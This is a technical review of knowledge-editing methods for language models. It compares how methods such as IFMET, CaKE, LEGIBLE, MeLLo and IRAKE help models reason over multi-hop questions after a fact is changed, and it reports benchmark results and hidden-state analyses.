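IFMET's second stage resembles training on the test, because it uses multi-hop prompts that end in the new object. Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by changing one at a time on a subset of MQuAKE. In the table, "direct recall" means the model ranks the new object above the old one when asked for the edited fact, and "preserved" refers to neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

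| Version, on GPT-J | Multi-hop | Direct recall | Preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.9 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| Full IFMET | 28.4 | 99.6 | 69.9 |
| No first stage | 23.1 | 66.6 | 62.6 |
| One-hop prompt in the deeper layers | 17.7 | 100.0 | 77.7 |
| Second edit not at the last token | 18.1 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| Two-hop prompt in the shallow layers | 15.1 | 99.6 | 70.3 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the two-hop prompts gave no benefit when PMET wrote them into the shallow layers. Exposure to such prompts is therefore not enough. In layers 3 to 8, the state at the final token probably contains little about Spain yet, so there is no useful key under which to store the answer. LLaMA 2 7B gave similar results.

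It is still unclear whether the repair carries over to new chains. The researchers built the prompts from relations that occur in MQuAKE and do not describe any step to exclude the tested chains. If the prompt and the test question both reach Spain through Barcelona, the model may have learned little beyond the answer to that question. When LLaMA 2 supplied the preceding facts instead of Wikidata, its multi-hop score fell only slightly, from 28.4% to 26.9%. This is mildly reassuring, but the model could have produced some of the same chains. A stronger test would use only questions that reach the edited fact through entities absent from the editing prompts.

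The drawbacks are clearer. Preservation of neighbouring facts fell by nearly nine points on GPT-J and eight on LLaMA 2, and each edit took up to twice as long.

### Choosing neurons or a circuit

IFMET edits the same layers for every fact. Two later methods instead use measurements of the model to choose what to change.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) study individual neurons in the MLP layers. They call a neuron a "value neuron" if it directly makes the answer more likely, and a "query neuron" if its main effect is to activate value neurons. Disabling a layer's 100 most important query neurons reduced GPT-J's performance on two-hop questions by 46.2% for one layer and 61.9% for another. ACE ranks layers by how much each kind of neuron contributes, then uses PMET with multi-hop prompts to edit the highest-ranked layers for both kinds.

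On MQuAKE questions that the unedited models nearly always got right, ACE averaged 46.5% with GPT-J and 58.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 37.0% and 20.8% for PMET. With GPT-J, ACE was ahead only on cases with two or more edits, whose answers are more often names newly written into the model. On cases with a single edit, it scored 45.3%, below PMET at 49.3% and MEMIT at 64.3%. With Qwen3-8B, ACE led in every group of cases.

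ACE gives little evidence about composition because Yang and colleagues don't separate their results by the position of the changed fact. They also chose the layers by running all the dataset's multi-hop questions, and added worked examples of reasoning to the editing prompts. Their account of GPT-J also places value neurons in layers 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers. However, ACE seems to do little damage to other facts. It scored 79.2% on preservation with GPT-J and 81.8% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.6% and 64.4% for PMET.

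MCircKE changes attention as well as MLP layers. Zhao and colleagues treat the network as a graph whose edges carry the output of one component into another. To find the edges that matter for a question, they compare two prompts, such as one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country and the same one about Lionel Messi's. Each edge e gets the score

φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average of ∂L/∂x,

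where x is the signal on the edge, L is the loss, and the average runs over five steps between the two prompts. MCircKE keeps the edges with the largest scores, regardless of sign. It then trains small added matrices in the components they connect, using only the edited fact, such as who Santos's country of citizenship now is.

The circuits are consistent with the second lookup happening in later layers. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the attention heads that mainly helped recover the bridge entity had a median layer of 23, and those that mainly helped produce the final answer had a median layer of 31. The separation is far from complete, since more heads helped with both steps than with either one alone.

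Zhao and colleagues also trained other parts of GPT-2 Large on 1,000 cases. Training the traced circuit gave 67.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for the whole network and 26.0% for the MLP layers alone. The whole-network and MLP-only versions recalled the edits about equally well, so changing attention seems to help the model use a fact it can already state. Training a random set of edges of the same size gave 15.1%, but this is a poor control because the model then recalled only 26.4% of the edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit's advantage over ROME was much smaller, at 46.2% to 39.0%.

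Unlike IFMET, MCircKE never trains the model on a two-hop prompt that ends in the new answer. After first-hop edits, the new bridge entity's median rank in the last-layer logit lens also improved from 1,072 to 34. This is better evidence that the method repaired composition than a higher score on newly written names would be. But the method traces its circuit on the tested chain, so a fairer test would use a circuit traced on a different question that depends on the same fact. Such a circuit might do nearly as well, since circuits from 200 cases overlapped much more than random sets would. The researchers leave reusing circuits to future work.

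In the reported experiments, edits with MCircKE changed scores on two general benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, by 0.10 and 0.24 points. Damage to a few facts about Portugal would barely affect scores on such broad tests, so it remains unclear how much the edits harm related knowledge.

### Editing neighbouring facts together

Joint Neighborhood Optimization, the method that Huang and colleagues tested on RippleEdits, writes some of the consequences of an edit into the model along with the edit itself. If Lennon marries Marie Curie, her spouse must become Lennon, while his birthplace must stay the same. Logical rules supply the facts that should change. The method then chooses a new value vᵢ for each of them by minimising

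Σ −log P(oᵢ\* | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

The first term favours values that produce the new objects oᵢ\*. The second penalises large changes, and dᵢ increases the penalty when a fact's key kᵢ is similar to the key of something that should stay the same. The third keeps the values of two facts close together when their keys are close, as measured by sᵢⱼ, because one matrix can't easily turn nearly identical keys into very different outputs. α and β weight the last two terms. If the chosen values still don't produce the intended objects, the method rejects the edit. Otherwise, it writes the values with AlphaEdit's projection.

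Both added terms matter. In LLaMA 3 8B, removing the second lowered relation specificity, the preservation of other facts about the subject, by 16.3 points. Removing the third lowered logical generalization by 10.9 points. But the method was slightly less reliable than AlphaEdit, with 96.2% of requested edits succeeding compared with 99.2%, partly because rejected edits count as failures.

This doesn't fix the model's ability to combine facts. The method stores more answers in the model, each under its own subject's name, but a question that refers to Lennon only through "Imagine" still doesn't produce his key in the edited layers.

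The preservation results show a weakness in keying edits to the subject. With LLaMA 3 8B, AlphaEdit preserved 99% of the neighbouring facts that Shi tested but scored only 55.7% on relation specificity in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. Shi's neighbouring facts have the same relation but a different subject, such as another musician's spouse, and therefore a different key. Relation specificity tests other facts about the same subject, whose key is nearly the same whichever fact the question asks for. An edit to Lennon's marriage is therefore much more likely to change the model's answer about his birthplace than its answer about Paul McCartney's marriage.

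The number of edits in the model also differed, because Shi restored the original weights after each case, while Huang and colleagues applied 839 requests to the same model, ten at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT did steadily more damage to neighbouring facts as single edits to GPT-J accumulated, although MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

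## Replacing a known fact by fine-tuning: why a model can state it but not reason from it

Fine-tuning handles second-hop edits better than first-hop edits, the opposite of locate-then-edit methods such as AlphaEdit. Shi fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters on one new fact at a time, worded seven ways. The models answered 81% to 89% of two-hop questions correctly after second-hop edits, where the new name is the answer, but only 30% after first-hop edits, where the new name is needed to find the answer. Yet they could state 97% to 100% of the new facts, and before the edits they had known 86% to 91% of the facts needed for the second hop.

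The unedited models correctly answered 51% to 54% of the same chains with the original facts, so the questions were not unusually hard. After one fact was changed, each model correctly answered only 35% to 37% of the chains it had previously answered correctly.

One explanation is that fine-tuning has trained the model only to repeat the new fact, not to reason with it, so it also needs training on questions that depend on the fact. The other is that fine-tuning stores the fact in a form that lets the model state it but that later layers can't use to look up other facts. If so, correcting the hidden state at the bridge should be enough for the model to reason from the new fact, without training on such questions.

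### Practice with clothes and page numbers

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, first studied why unedited models fail two-hop questions. They used Patchscopes to check whether the bridge entity was readable at the question's last token. In Llama 3 8B, it was readable there in 68% of the questions the model answered correctly, 60% of the failures where the model could use the same second fact in some other question, and 18% of the failures where it could never use that fact. They infer that the bridge entity is sometimes represented too weakly and sometimes doesn't reach the last token at all.

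As a remedy, CaKE fine-tunes the model on plain statements of the new fact and on a set of tasks for each edit. For an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, one task has three people wearing red, blue and green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. In another, Japan appears on page 6 of a book and China on page 72, and the model must give the page on which the person's country appears. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the tasks don't give away the answers to the test questions.

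On MQuAKE questions of two to four hops, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.4% after CaKE and 24.9% after fine-tuning without the tasks. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 57.3% and 27.6%. However, ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline because it had taught the facts badly. When asked about each fact in the chain separately, Qwen2.5-7B got 35.1% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.6% after CaKE. With Llama 3 70B, both methods scored about 93% on the separate facts, and CaKE's lead on multi-hop questions shrank to 12.2 points (65.4% against 53.2%).

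Shi's version of ordinary fine-tuning, which used paraphrases, taught the models nearly all the facts. CaKE beat it by only four to seven points on the usual mixture of two-hop questions. When the edited fact was the first hop, CaKE scored 27%, 34% and 31% on the three models, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 30% on each.

The design of the tasks suggests why. In the clothing task, the prompt identifies the person and the model supplies the new citizenship, which is practice for a second-hop edit. In the book task, the model uses the new fact as a first step, but the prompt supplies the second step. Neither task requires the model to go from the person to Japan and then recall something it already knew about Japan, as a first-hop edit does.

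### Background stories and self-written questions

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that updating knowledge is fundamentally a reasoning problem. Their practice questions do require stored knowledge. The method has three steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 writes a short news story that presents the new fact as real. For an edit making Japan the birthplace of baseball, the story reports that archaeologists have found rulebooks from 1630.
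2. The model that will receive the edit writes questions that need both the new fact and something it already knows. For an edit making Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, one question asks for the currency of the country where the winner of the 1964 Nobel Peace Prize holds citizenship.
3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers each question with the story in its prompt. The student learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

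Training minimises

D_KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q)),

where c is the story, q the question and r the response. θ stands for the teacher's weights, which are the original ones, and θ′ for the student's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree.

The researchers wrote 341 MQuAKE edits into each model at once, with about 30 practice questions per edit. The table gives the percentage of multi-hop questions the models then answered correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

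| Training | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact | 23.7 | 24.9 |
| Teacher and story, single-hop questions | 36.0 | 52.6 |
| Teacher and story, multi-hop questions | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| Teacher and bare fact, multi-hop questions | 77.0 | 72.0 |

The second and third rows have the same kind of teacher and similar numbers of questions, so the large difference comes from the content of the questions. The stories help, but multi-hop practice with a bare fact still does much better than single-hop practice with a story.

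It is less certain what the models learned from this practice. The practice questions about King's new citizenship include ones about his country's capital and official language, and MQuAKE tests the same kinds of fact. A model trained to answer "Hanoi" when asked for the capital of King's country can repeat that answer in the test without using the fact that he is now a citizen of Vietnam. Gao and colleagues also tested reworded questions, on which Llama scored 82.7%, but a reworded question still needs the same second fact. They don't report results for second facts that were absent from practice, or separate first-hop from second-hop edits.

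FictBio, another dataset, provides a small test that is harder to pass by memorising answers. It contains realistic changes, such as a new head of government, but the people in the new posts are invented. Its 32 hardest questions each require two or three new facts, while the practice questions are built around one. Without written steps, Qwen3 got 71.9% of these 32 questions right after multi-hop practice and 62.5% after single-hop practice. Llama got 66.7% and 43.8%. Multi-hop practice still helped more, although the difference for Qwen3 is only about three questions.

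Writing out the steps raised Qwen3's score on the 32 FictBio questions to 99.0% but lowered its MQuAKE score from 89.0% to 43.6%. When it failed, the model often produced the new fact in its reasoning, labelled it fictional and went back to the old one. MQuAKE's edits are much stranger than FictBio's, even after Gao and colleagues removed the most implausible ones. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised the MQuAKE score with written steps to 83.0%.

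### The hidden state at the bridge

Shi argues for the second explanation by first testing in which layers unedited models use the bridge entity. The experiment takes a reference state for a country, which is the hidden state at the end of the country's name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Portugal". It then inserts that state into a two-hop question, at the end of the phrase that describes the country. The phrase is unchanged, but its hidden state now represents Portugal.

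Inserting the reference state in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy on the second hop from between 3% and 6% to between 20% and 26%. Naming the country in the question gave 22% to 34%, so inserting the state achieved most of the same effect. Inserting it in late layers didn't help. Shi also blocked later tokens from attending to the bridge. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking from layer 24 of 28 onwards barely reduced accuracy, while blocking from early layers removed a large share of the correct answers. The second hop therefore depends on what the hidden state at the bridge represents across many layers, up to about layer 24.

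After an edit, the state at the bridge should resemble the reference state for the new entity. Shi measured the relative squared distance between the two,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the hidden state at the bridge in the test question and e is the reference state. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. Training on the new fact had moved the bridge slightly away from the new entity. The bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit, and in only 37% or 38% after either kind of training.

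#### Replacing the old entity with the new one

This could be a by-product of the failure rather than its cause, so Shi replaced only the hidden state at the bridge in the fine-tuned models. For example, after an edit that changed the origin of gelato from Italy to Portugal, Shi inserted the reference state for Portugal. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy after first-hop edits from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

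The table compares the three models on fill-in-the-blank versions of the 213 questions, which are somewhat harder for the models than the full test. All figures are percentages.

| Model state | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, new entity inserted | 54–55 | 35–45 | 45–51 |
| Unedited, new entity inserted | 68 | 57 | 58 |
| Unedited, original facts | 51 | 43 | 45 |

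The experiment helps interpret old answers such as "Rome" for the capital of gelato's country. If the model were using a memorised link from gelato to Rome, changing the country that the bridge represents would not affect its answer. In many of the failures, then, the second lookup seems to have run properly but started from the old country. Yao and colleagues also found evidence that such memorised links are weaker than they look. They picked questions that Llama 3 8B could answer even without the first relation, which suggests a shortcut, and edited the first fact with AlphaEdit. About 65% of the answers changed to the correct new ones.

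With the same state inserted, all three models did worse after fine-tuning than they did unedited, by 13 or 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B (first two rows of the table). This doesn't quite fit Shi's conclusion that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong. Fine-tuning must do some other damage too. For example, it may make the new name so likely that the model gives it whatever the question asks, which would help explain why bridge answers are a common error after fine-tuning.

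The reverse test used models trained by Shi's method, in which the bridge does represent the new entity. Putting the old entity back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. Changing the bridge can therefore either repair or break the reasoning, which is much stronger evidence than the distances alone.

### LEGIBLE: training the bridge directly

If the state at the bridge is wrong, training can correct it. For an edit (s, r, o → o\*), Shi's method, LEGIBLE, minimises

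L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep).

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the sentences that state the new fact, and w, set to 3, weights the two added terms. The first is

L_read = ‖h_t(d(s)) − e_t(o\*)‖² / ‖e_t(o\*)‖².

Here d(s) is a phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h_t(d(s)) is the edited model's hidden state at the end of that phrase in layer t. The target, e_t(o\*), is the unedited model's reference state for the new entity, in this example Latvia, at the same layer. The loss averages over four such phrases. Shi chose t as the layer where the second hop stops depending on the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B.

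The second term keeps other subjects of the same relation in place:

L_keep = average over s′ of ‖h_t(d(s′)) − h⁰_t(d(s′))‖² / ‖h⁰_t(d(s′))‖².

The subjects s′ are three other people whose citizenship should not change, and h⁰ is the hidden state in the unedited model. The training data contains no two-hop questions. The model itself generates the descriptive phrases from a template of the relation.

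Shi compared LEGIBLE with several other ways of training the same models. "Self-distillation" is a smaller version of Gao and colleagues' method, with about five practice questions per edit. BRACE, from *Anchoring the Bridge Across Hops* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), adds the same descriptions to the bridge entity in both facts, for example "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota". This gives the model more information to connect the two facts. LRSD is the layer-matching method of Dai and colleagues.

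The table gives percent accuracy on the 213 questions about first-hop edits. The second figure in each cell uses Shi's stricter scoring, which also counts an output as wrong if it names the bridge or the old answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original facts | 54 / 35 | 51 / 30 | 52 / 37 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30 / 15 | 30 / 11 | 30 / 21 |
| CaKE | 27 / 14 | 34 / 18 | 31 / 20 |
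| Self-distillation | 34 / 20 | 38 / 17 | 38 / 27 |
| BRACE | 36 / – | 37 / – | 36 / – |
| LRSD | 23 / 15 | 11 / 3 | 25 / 17 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 / 50 | 62 / 45 | 63 / 53 |

LEGIBLE is well ahead under either score, so lenient marking doesn't explain its advantage. With 213 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is small compared with LEGIBLE's lead over other methods. Its lead over the original facts is narrower on Llama and Qwen3, but still unlikely to be due to chance.

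BRACE's result is less certain. Tang and colleagues designed the method for pairs of invented facts, and Shi had to adapt it to edits of real ones. A model trained with BRACE also puts a description before every name it gives, so Shi allowed BRACE longer answers than the other methods. Under the usual limit of ten tokens, BRACE scored 24% to 26%.

LEGIBLE doesn't seem to depend on familiar wording. About three-quarters of the test questions describe the bridge in words that never occurred in its training, and accuracy on those was 62% to 69%. In 31 of the 213 questions, the answer appeared in the training sentences, as in "which Asian country". Excluding those questions, LEGIBLE scored 66%, 57% and 57%.

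#### Why a new fact can work better than an old one

Surprisingly, models reason better with an edited fact than with one learned in their original training. Shi suggests that models can also state many of their original facts without being able to reason from them. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, without changing their content. Accuracy on questions that also required a second fact, of a kind that never appeared in training, rose from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%.

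This may explain part of the compositionality gap in unedited models, at least small ones. But each fact has to be repaired separately. Rewriting 120 facts about one relation barely changed the model's use of other facts about that relation, which went from 54% to 56%.

### What the hidden state has to resemble

To find out which feature of LEGIBLE matters, Shi changed only the target for the bridge and kept the layer, weight and descriptive phrases the same.

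| Target for the bridge | Accuracy across the three models, % |
|---|---|
| Reference state for the new entity | 62–71 |
| State just before the model repeats the new name | 49–67 |
| Model's state when the prompt contains the new fact | 25–32 |
| Input embedding of the new name | 25–27 |
| Output embedding of the new name | 22–23 |
| Reference state for an unrelated entity | 15–23 |

In their experiments with added losses, Balesni and colleagues tried targets close to these two embeddings, which may be why the losses had so little effect. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* also proposed a mismatch between producing a name and looking up a fact about it, and the low scores are consistent with that.

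The second row complicates that idea. Those states come from a prompt that has already given the name and is about to make the model repeat it, so they are certainly suited to producing the name, yet they worked far better than the embeddings. Shi's explanation is that they also carry the model's representation of the entity. The contrast between a fact stored "to say" and one stored "to read" is therefore too simple. Success seems to depend on whether the hidden state resembles one that the same layer normally receives when the text mentions the entity. Fu and colleagues' looped model fits this view, because its second lookup started again from the first layer, where token embeddings normally enter, and supplying token embeddings there repaired it.

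Across 18 versions of training on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the share of layers in which the bridge was nearer to the new entity than to the old one. A close relationship is unsurprising among the several versions that are variants of LEGIBLE with different strengths or targets. Results within methods that never target the bridge's state are more informative. After ordinary fine-tuning, CaKE or training with the logit-lens loss, models correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions in which the bridge mostly resembled the new entity, and 14% to 24% of the others. AlphaEdit also fits the pattern, with a bridge that resembled the new entity in 68% of the layers and an accuracy of 53%.

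### Other facts and a larger model

On the 1,380 two-hop questions in Balesni and colleagues' benchmark of invented people and real things, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% with ordinary fine-tuning to 49%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 11% to 41%. Training with the added losses from the original study reached at most 22%. When the question named the real thing and required only the second hop, Llama scored 67% and Qwen 66%. Two-hop accuracy with LEGIBLE was therefore still about a quarter below that level for Llama and two-fifths below it for Qwen.

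The original study did not establish whether representing the bridge correctly would help. Here it clearly did. The harder case, in which both facts are invented, remains untested.

The rerun of LRSD is less informative because the training severely damaged the model. Llama 3 8B afterwards correctly answered only 7% of the unrelated questions it had previously got right, so LRSD's low scores are weak evidence against Dai and colleagues' diagnosis that facts are stored in the wrong layers. Shi taught one fact at a time using the released settings, which were probably too strong because they came from experiments teaching 1,000 facts at once. Although Dai and colleagues call the problem one of routing and Shi calls it one of writing, both hold that the model has the fact but its middle layers don't receive it in a usable form.

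On the part of RippleEdits that tests first-hop edits, LEGIBLE scored 63%, 49% and 56% on the three models, about twice CaKE's scores. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested, it scored 78% on MQuAKE's first-hop edits, compared with 38% for ordinary fine-tuning, 42% for CaKE and 61% for the unedited model with the original facts. Doubling the size of the model helped every method a little, but the others still scored far below LEGIBLE. Nobody has tried LEGIBLE on models as large as Gao and colleagues' or on any leading commercial model.

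### Damage to related facts

LEGIBLE still makes models forget a lot. The table shows the percentage of a model's correct answers that remained correct after an edit. "Related" questions are about the same relation for a different subject, such as another person's citizenship.

| Training | Facts | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Related | 42 | 26 | 33 |
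| Ordinary fine-tuning | Unrelated | 83 | 65 | 75 |
| CaKE | Related | 39 | 25 | 31 |
| CaKE | Unrelated | 82 | 71 | 75 |
| LEGIBLE | Related | 66 | 46 | 62 |
| LEGIBLE | Unrelated | 92 | 79 | 92 |

LEGIBLE does less harm than the other kinds of fine-tuning, but after a single edit to one person's citizenship, Llama still gets wrong more than half of the questions about other people's citizenship that it used to answer correctly. AlphaEdit preserved at least 93% of related facts in the same tests. Yao and colleagues had reported that CaKE barely changed scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, which shows that those benchmarks detect little of this kind of damage.

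Part of the problem may be easy to fix. In trials on 100 other cases, protecting 30 neighbouring subjects instead of three raised the share of related facts that Qwen2.5-7B preserved from 64% to 80%, without making it worse at using the new fact. But Shi tested the MQuAKE edits one at a time, so it is unclear how the damage would build up over hundreds of edits.

### What practice can still explain

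Shi's results are evidence that practice is ineffective as CaKE provides it, and in small amounts of the kind Gao and colleagues use, but they don't show that practice fails in general. Gao and colleagues trained much larger models on about six times as many questions per edit. Those models scored 85% to 89%, higher than any of LEGIBLE's scores on first-hop edits, though the mixture of questions was different and probably easier.

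The two explanations may also describe the same change. In transformers trained from scratch, practice with two-hop questions made an entity's representation interchangeable between facts, so enough practice might put the bridge into a usable form even without a loss term that trains for this directly. Gao and colleagues didn't examine their models' hidden states. A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this by training a model on questions about the currency and food of King's new country, then testing it only on the capital and head of state. If the model did well, practice would have made the new citizenship usable in general; otherwise, the model would have learned a list of answers.

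Training on CaKE's practice tasks has a clearer advantage when the edited fact is the second hop. On RippleEdits questions of this kind, CaKE scored 96%, 80% and 100% on the three models, compared with 76% to 80% for ordinary fine-tuning, though there were only 25 to 40 questions per model. Adding CaKE's tasks to LEGIBLE raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the usual mixture of two-hop questions from 83% to 87%, but lowered its score on first-hop edits from 71% to 64%.

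Models may also need practice with written reasoning. Qwen3 tended to recall an edit, dismiss it as fictional and return to the old fact, even though it had already retrieved the bridge entity and written it down. Training on written reasoning largely fixed this, but Shi tested LEGIBLE only on questions that the models answered directly, without written reasoning.

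## Stating the new fact in the prompt, and altering a written step

Writing out the steps turns a two-hop question into two direct lookups. After the Cobain edit, a model can answer "Who performed Imagine?" with "Kurt Cobain" and then answer "Who is Kurt Cobain's spouse?" Each question names its subject, as the training text usually did, so it no longer matters which layer holds which fact.

The model still has to split the question correctly, give the new answer to the first part, keep using that answer, and recall whom Cobain married. It can fail at any of these, which is why writing out the steps helped GPT-J so little after weight edits, even though it could state the separate facts.

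### MeLLo: looking up each step

Along with their benchmark, Zhong and colleagues proposed MeLLo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores every edit as a sentence in an external memory. Four worked examples in the prompt show the model how to split a question into sub-questions and draft an answer to each. After each draft, a search program finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the sub-question. The model adopts the edit if it contradicts the draft, and then writes the next sub-question either way.

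One of their examples asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen:

| Sub-question | Draft answer | Closest stored edit | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
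| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

The search always returns an edit, even when none applies, so the model must reject the edits about the Camerons and Seattle. A mistake can also change the rest of the chain. If the model had kept "United States" in the second row, the Seattle edit would have applied in the third.

MeLLo did much better than the weight-editing methods of 2023. With the edits for one case in memory, GPT-J with MeLLo answered 38.9% of the fictitious cases correctly, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with written steps. With the edits for all 3,000 cases, the scores fell to 14.2% for MeLLo and 5.4% for MEMIT. The score for GPT-3.5 with MeLLo fell from 52.1% to 30.9%.

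Part of that fall came from the search, which found every edit a case needed 88.1% of the time with one case in memory but only 59.7% with 3,000. Search failures don't explain all the errors, because even with one case in memory, GPT-3.5 had the right edits and still gave a wrong answer in at least 36% of cases (88.1 minus 52.1).

### Checking the path as well as the answer

MeLLo writes down its intermediate answers, so researchers can check them. *PokeMQA* checked them with its stricter score, which requires the whole path to be right. It also introduced a method of the same name, in which two small trained classifiers, rather than the language model, spot conflicts by deciding whether a stored edit answers the current sub-question. If an edit does, the model has to use it.

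The table gives the percentage of cases with a correct final answer, then the percentage with a correct path. The memory held the edits for one case at a time.

| Model and method | Real changes | Fictitious edits |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, MeLLo | 97.7 / 0.2 | 33.6 / 9.9 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, PokeMQA | 75.4 / 60.4 | 44.1 / 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 88.1 / 52.8 | 57.4 / 28.8 |
| GPT-3.5, PokeMQA | 77.0 / 68.1 | 67.3 / 56.4 |

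On the real changes, LLaMA 2 with MeLLo got nearly every answer right but almost no reasoning paths right. An example from GPT-3.5 suggests how this can happen. The question asked for the head of state of the country the band Buckcherry comes from. The model's draft answer for the country was "United States", and the search returned the edit naming Joe Biden as head of state. The model then output that there was no contradiction, gave "Joe Biden" as the answer to the sub-question about the country, and stopped.

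Each real-change case has only one edit, so with one case in memory, every search returns that edit. If that edit contains the final answer, a model can succeed by copying the search result. When memory held the edits for all the cases, LLaMA 2's accuracy with MeLLo fell to 62.6%.

The scoring behind the 0.2% is somewhat harsh, because a path also fails if the model merges two steps into one. In the Buckcherry example, the model did identify the United States, and the edit it copied was the fact it needed next. But it would probably have written "Joe Biden" no matter which country it had named.

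### When the sub-question doesn't match the edit

A lookup system can also miss an edit when its sub-question is reasonable but doesn't match the stored fact. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, call this edit skipping. Suppose the memory contains a new US president and the question is where the First Lady was born. If the model's first sub-question is "Who is the First Lady?", that sub-question covers two hops at once, and the system may never look up the president. A sub-question can also be too fine-grained. In one test case, an edit placed Los Angeles in Asia, but the model's sub-question was which state Los Angeles is in, so the edit didn't match.

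The IRAKE method searches the memory before splitting the question. It retrieves the three edits most similar to the whole question, and the model picks the most useful one. IRAKE then shows the model the question that this edit answers, such as "Which continent is Los Angeles in?", as a guide to what to ask. It doesn't show the edit at this stage, because a statement that contradicts the model's knowledge might disrupt its reasoning. IRAKE also shows the model how the model solved a similar earlier question.

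On the 2,002 MQuAKE cases without conflicting edits, with all the edits in memory, Llama 3 8B scored as follows:

| Method | Correct answer, % | Correct path, % |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.3 | 7.3 |
| PokeMQA | 36.8 | 25.0 |
| IRAKE without guidance from edits | 42.1 | 31.5 |
| IRAKE | 55.2 | 44.8 |

Using the edits to guide IRAKE's sub-questions added about 13 points to each score, which gives a rough idea of how much mismatched sub-questions matter. The guidance can also mislead the model. For a question about the country where "Danse Macabre" originated, an edit about the writer of "Danse Russe" led the model to ask who wrote "Danse Macabre". IRAKE keeps an unguided version of each step and returns to it if the guided version finds no edits, but this added only about one point. IRAKE is also slower than PokeMQA, taking 14.6 seconds per case compared with 5.4.

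The opposite mistake is to apply an edit unrelated to the question. Simon and Ewetz (2025), in *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis*, trace some of these errors to similar names. They combined 50 people called John with ten relations and compared the resulting descriptions using a similarity score common in earlier systems. Descriptions of different Johns often scored as high as exact matches. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, separated them much better.

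Their method, CHECK, also looks for sub-questions in the wrong order. It labels each relation's input and output as a person, place or thing. "Born in" takes a person and gives a place, so the next relation must accept a place. If the types don't fit, CHECK rearranges the relations or has the model try again. This can't catch every error, because relations such as "the spouse of the child" and "the child of the spouse" both go from person to person, so either order passes.

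With Vicuna-7B, CHECK got 47.6% of the 3,000 cases right, compared with 31.0% for PokeMQA. Simon and Ewetz also scored each wording of a question separately, which most papers do not do. CHECK answered 30.9% of these individual questions correctly, so allowing three attempts per case raised its score by more than half.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A simpler approach puts the edits in the prompt and has the model write all its reasoning steps in a single pass. In *Reason-KE++*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. They added the rewards one at a time to measure each one's effect. The table gives percentages averaged over prompts with and without irrelevant edits.

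| Training | Final answer right | Right number of steps | Intermediate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.9 | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| + reward for the final answer | 94.7 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| + reward for the format | 95.6 | 39.8 | 29.7 |
| + reward for the number of steps | 95.4 | 90.2 | 78.2 |
| + reward for intermediate answers | 95.6 | 94.7 | 87.3 |

Rewarding only the final answer produced a model that got 94.7% of its final answers right but only 16.3% of its intermediate answers. In the first row, the intermediate answers were already about as bad after the worked examples alone, so the reward mainly improved the final answers. This doesn't support Wu and colleagues' claim that this kind of reward makes the reasoning collapse.

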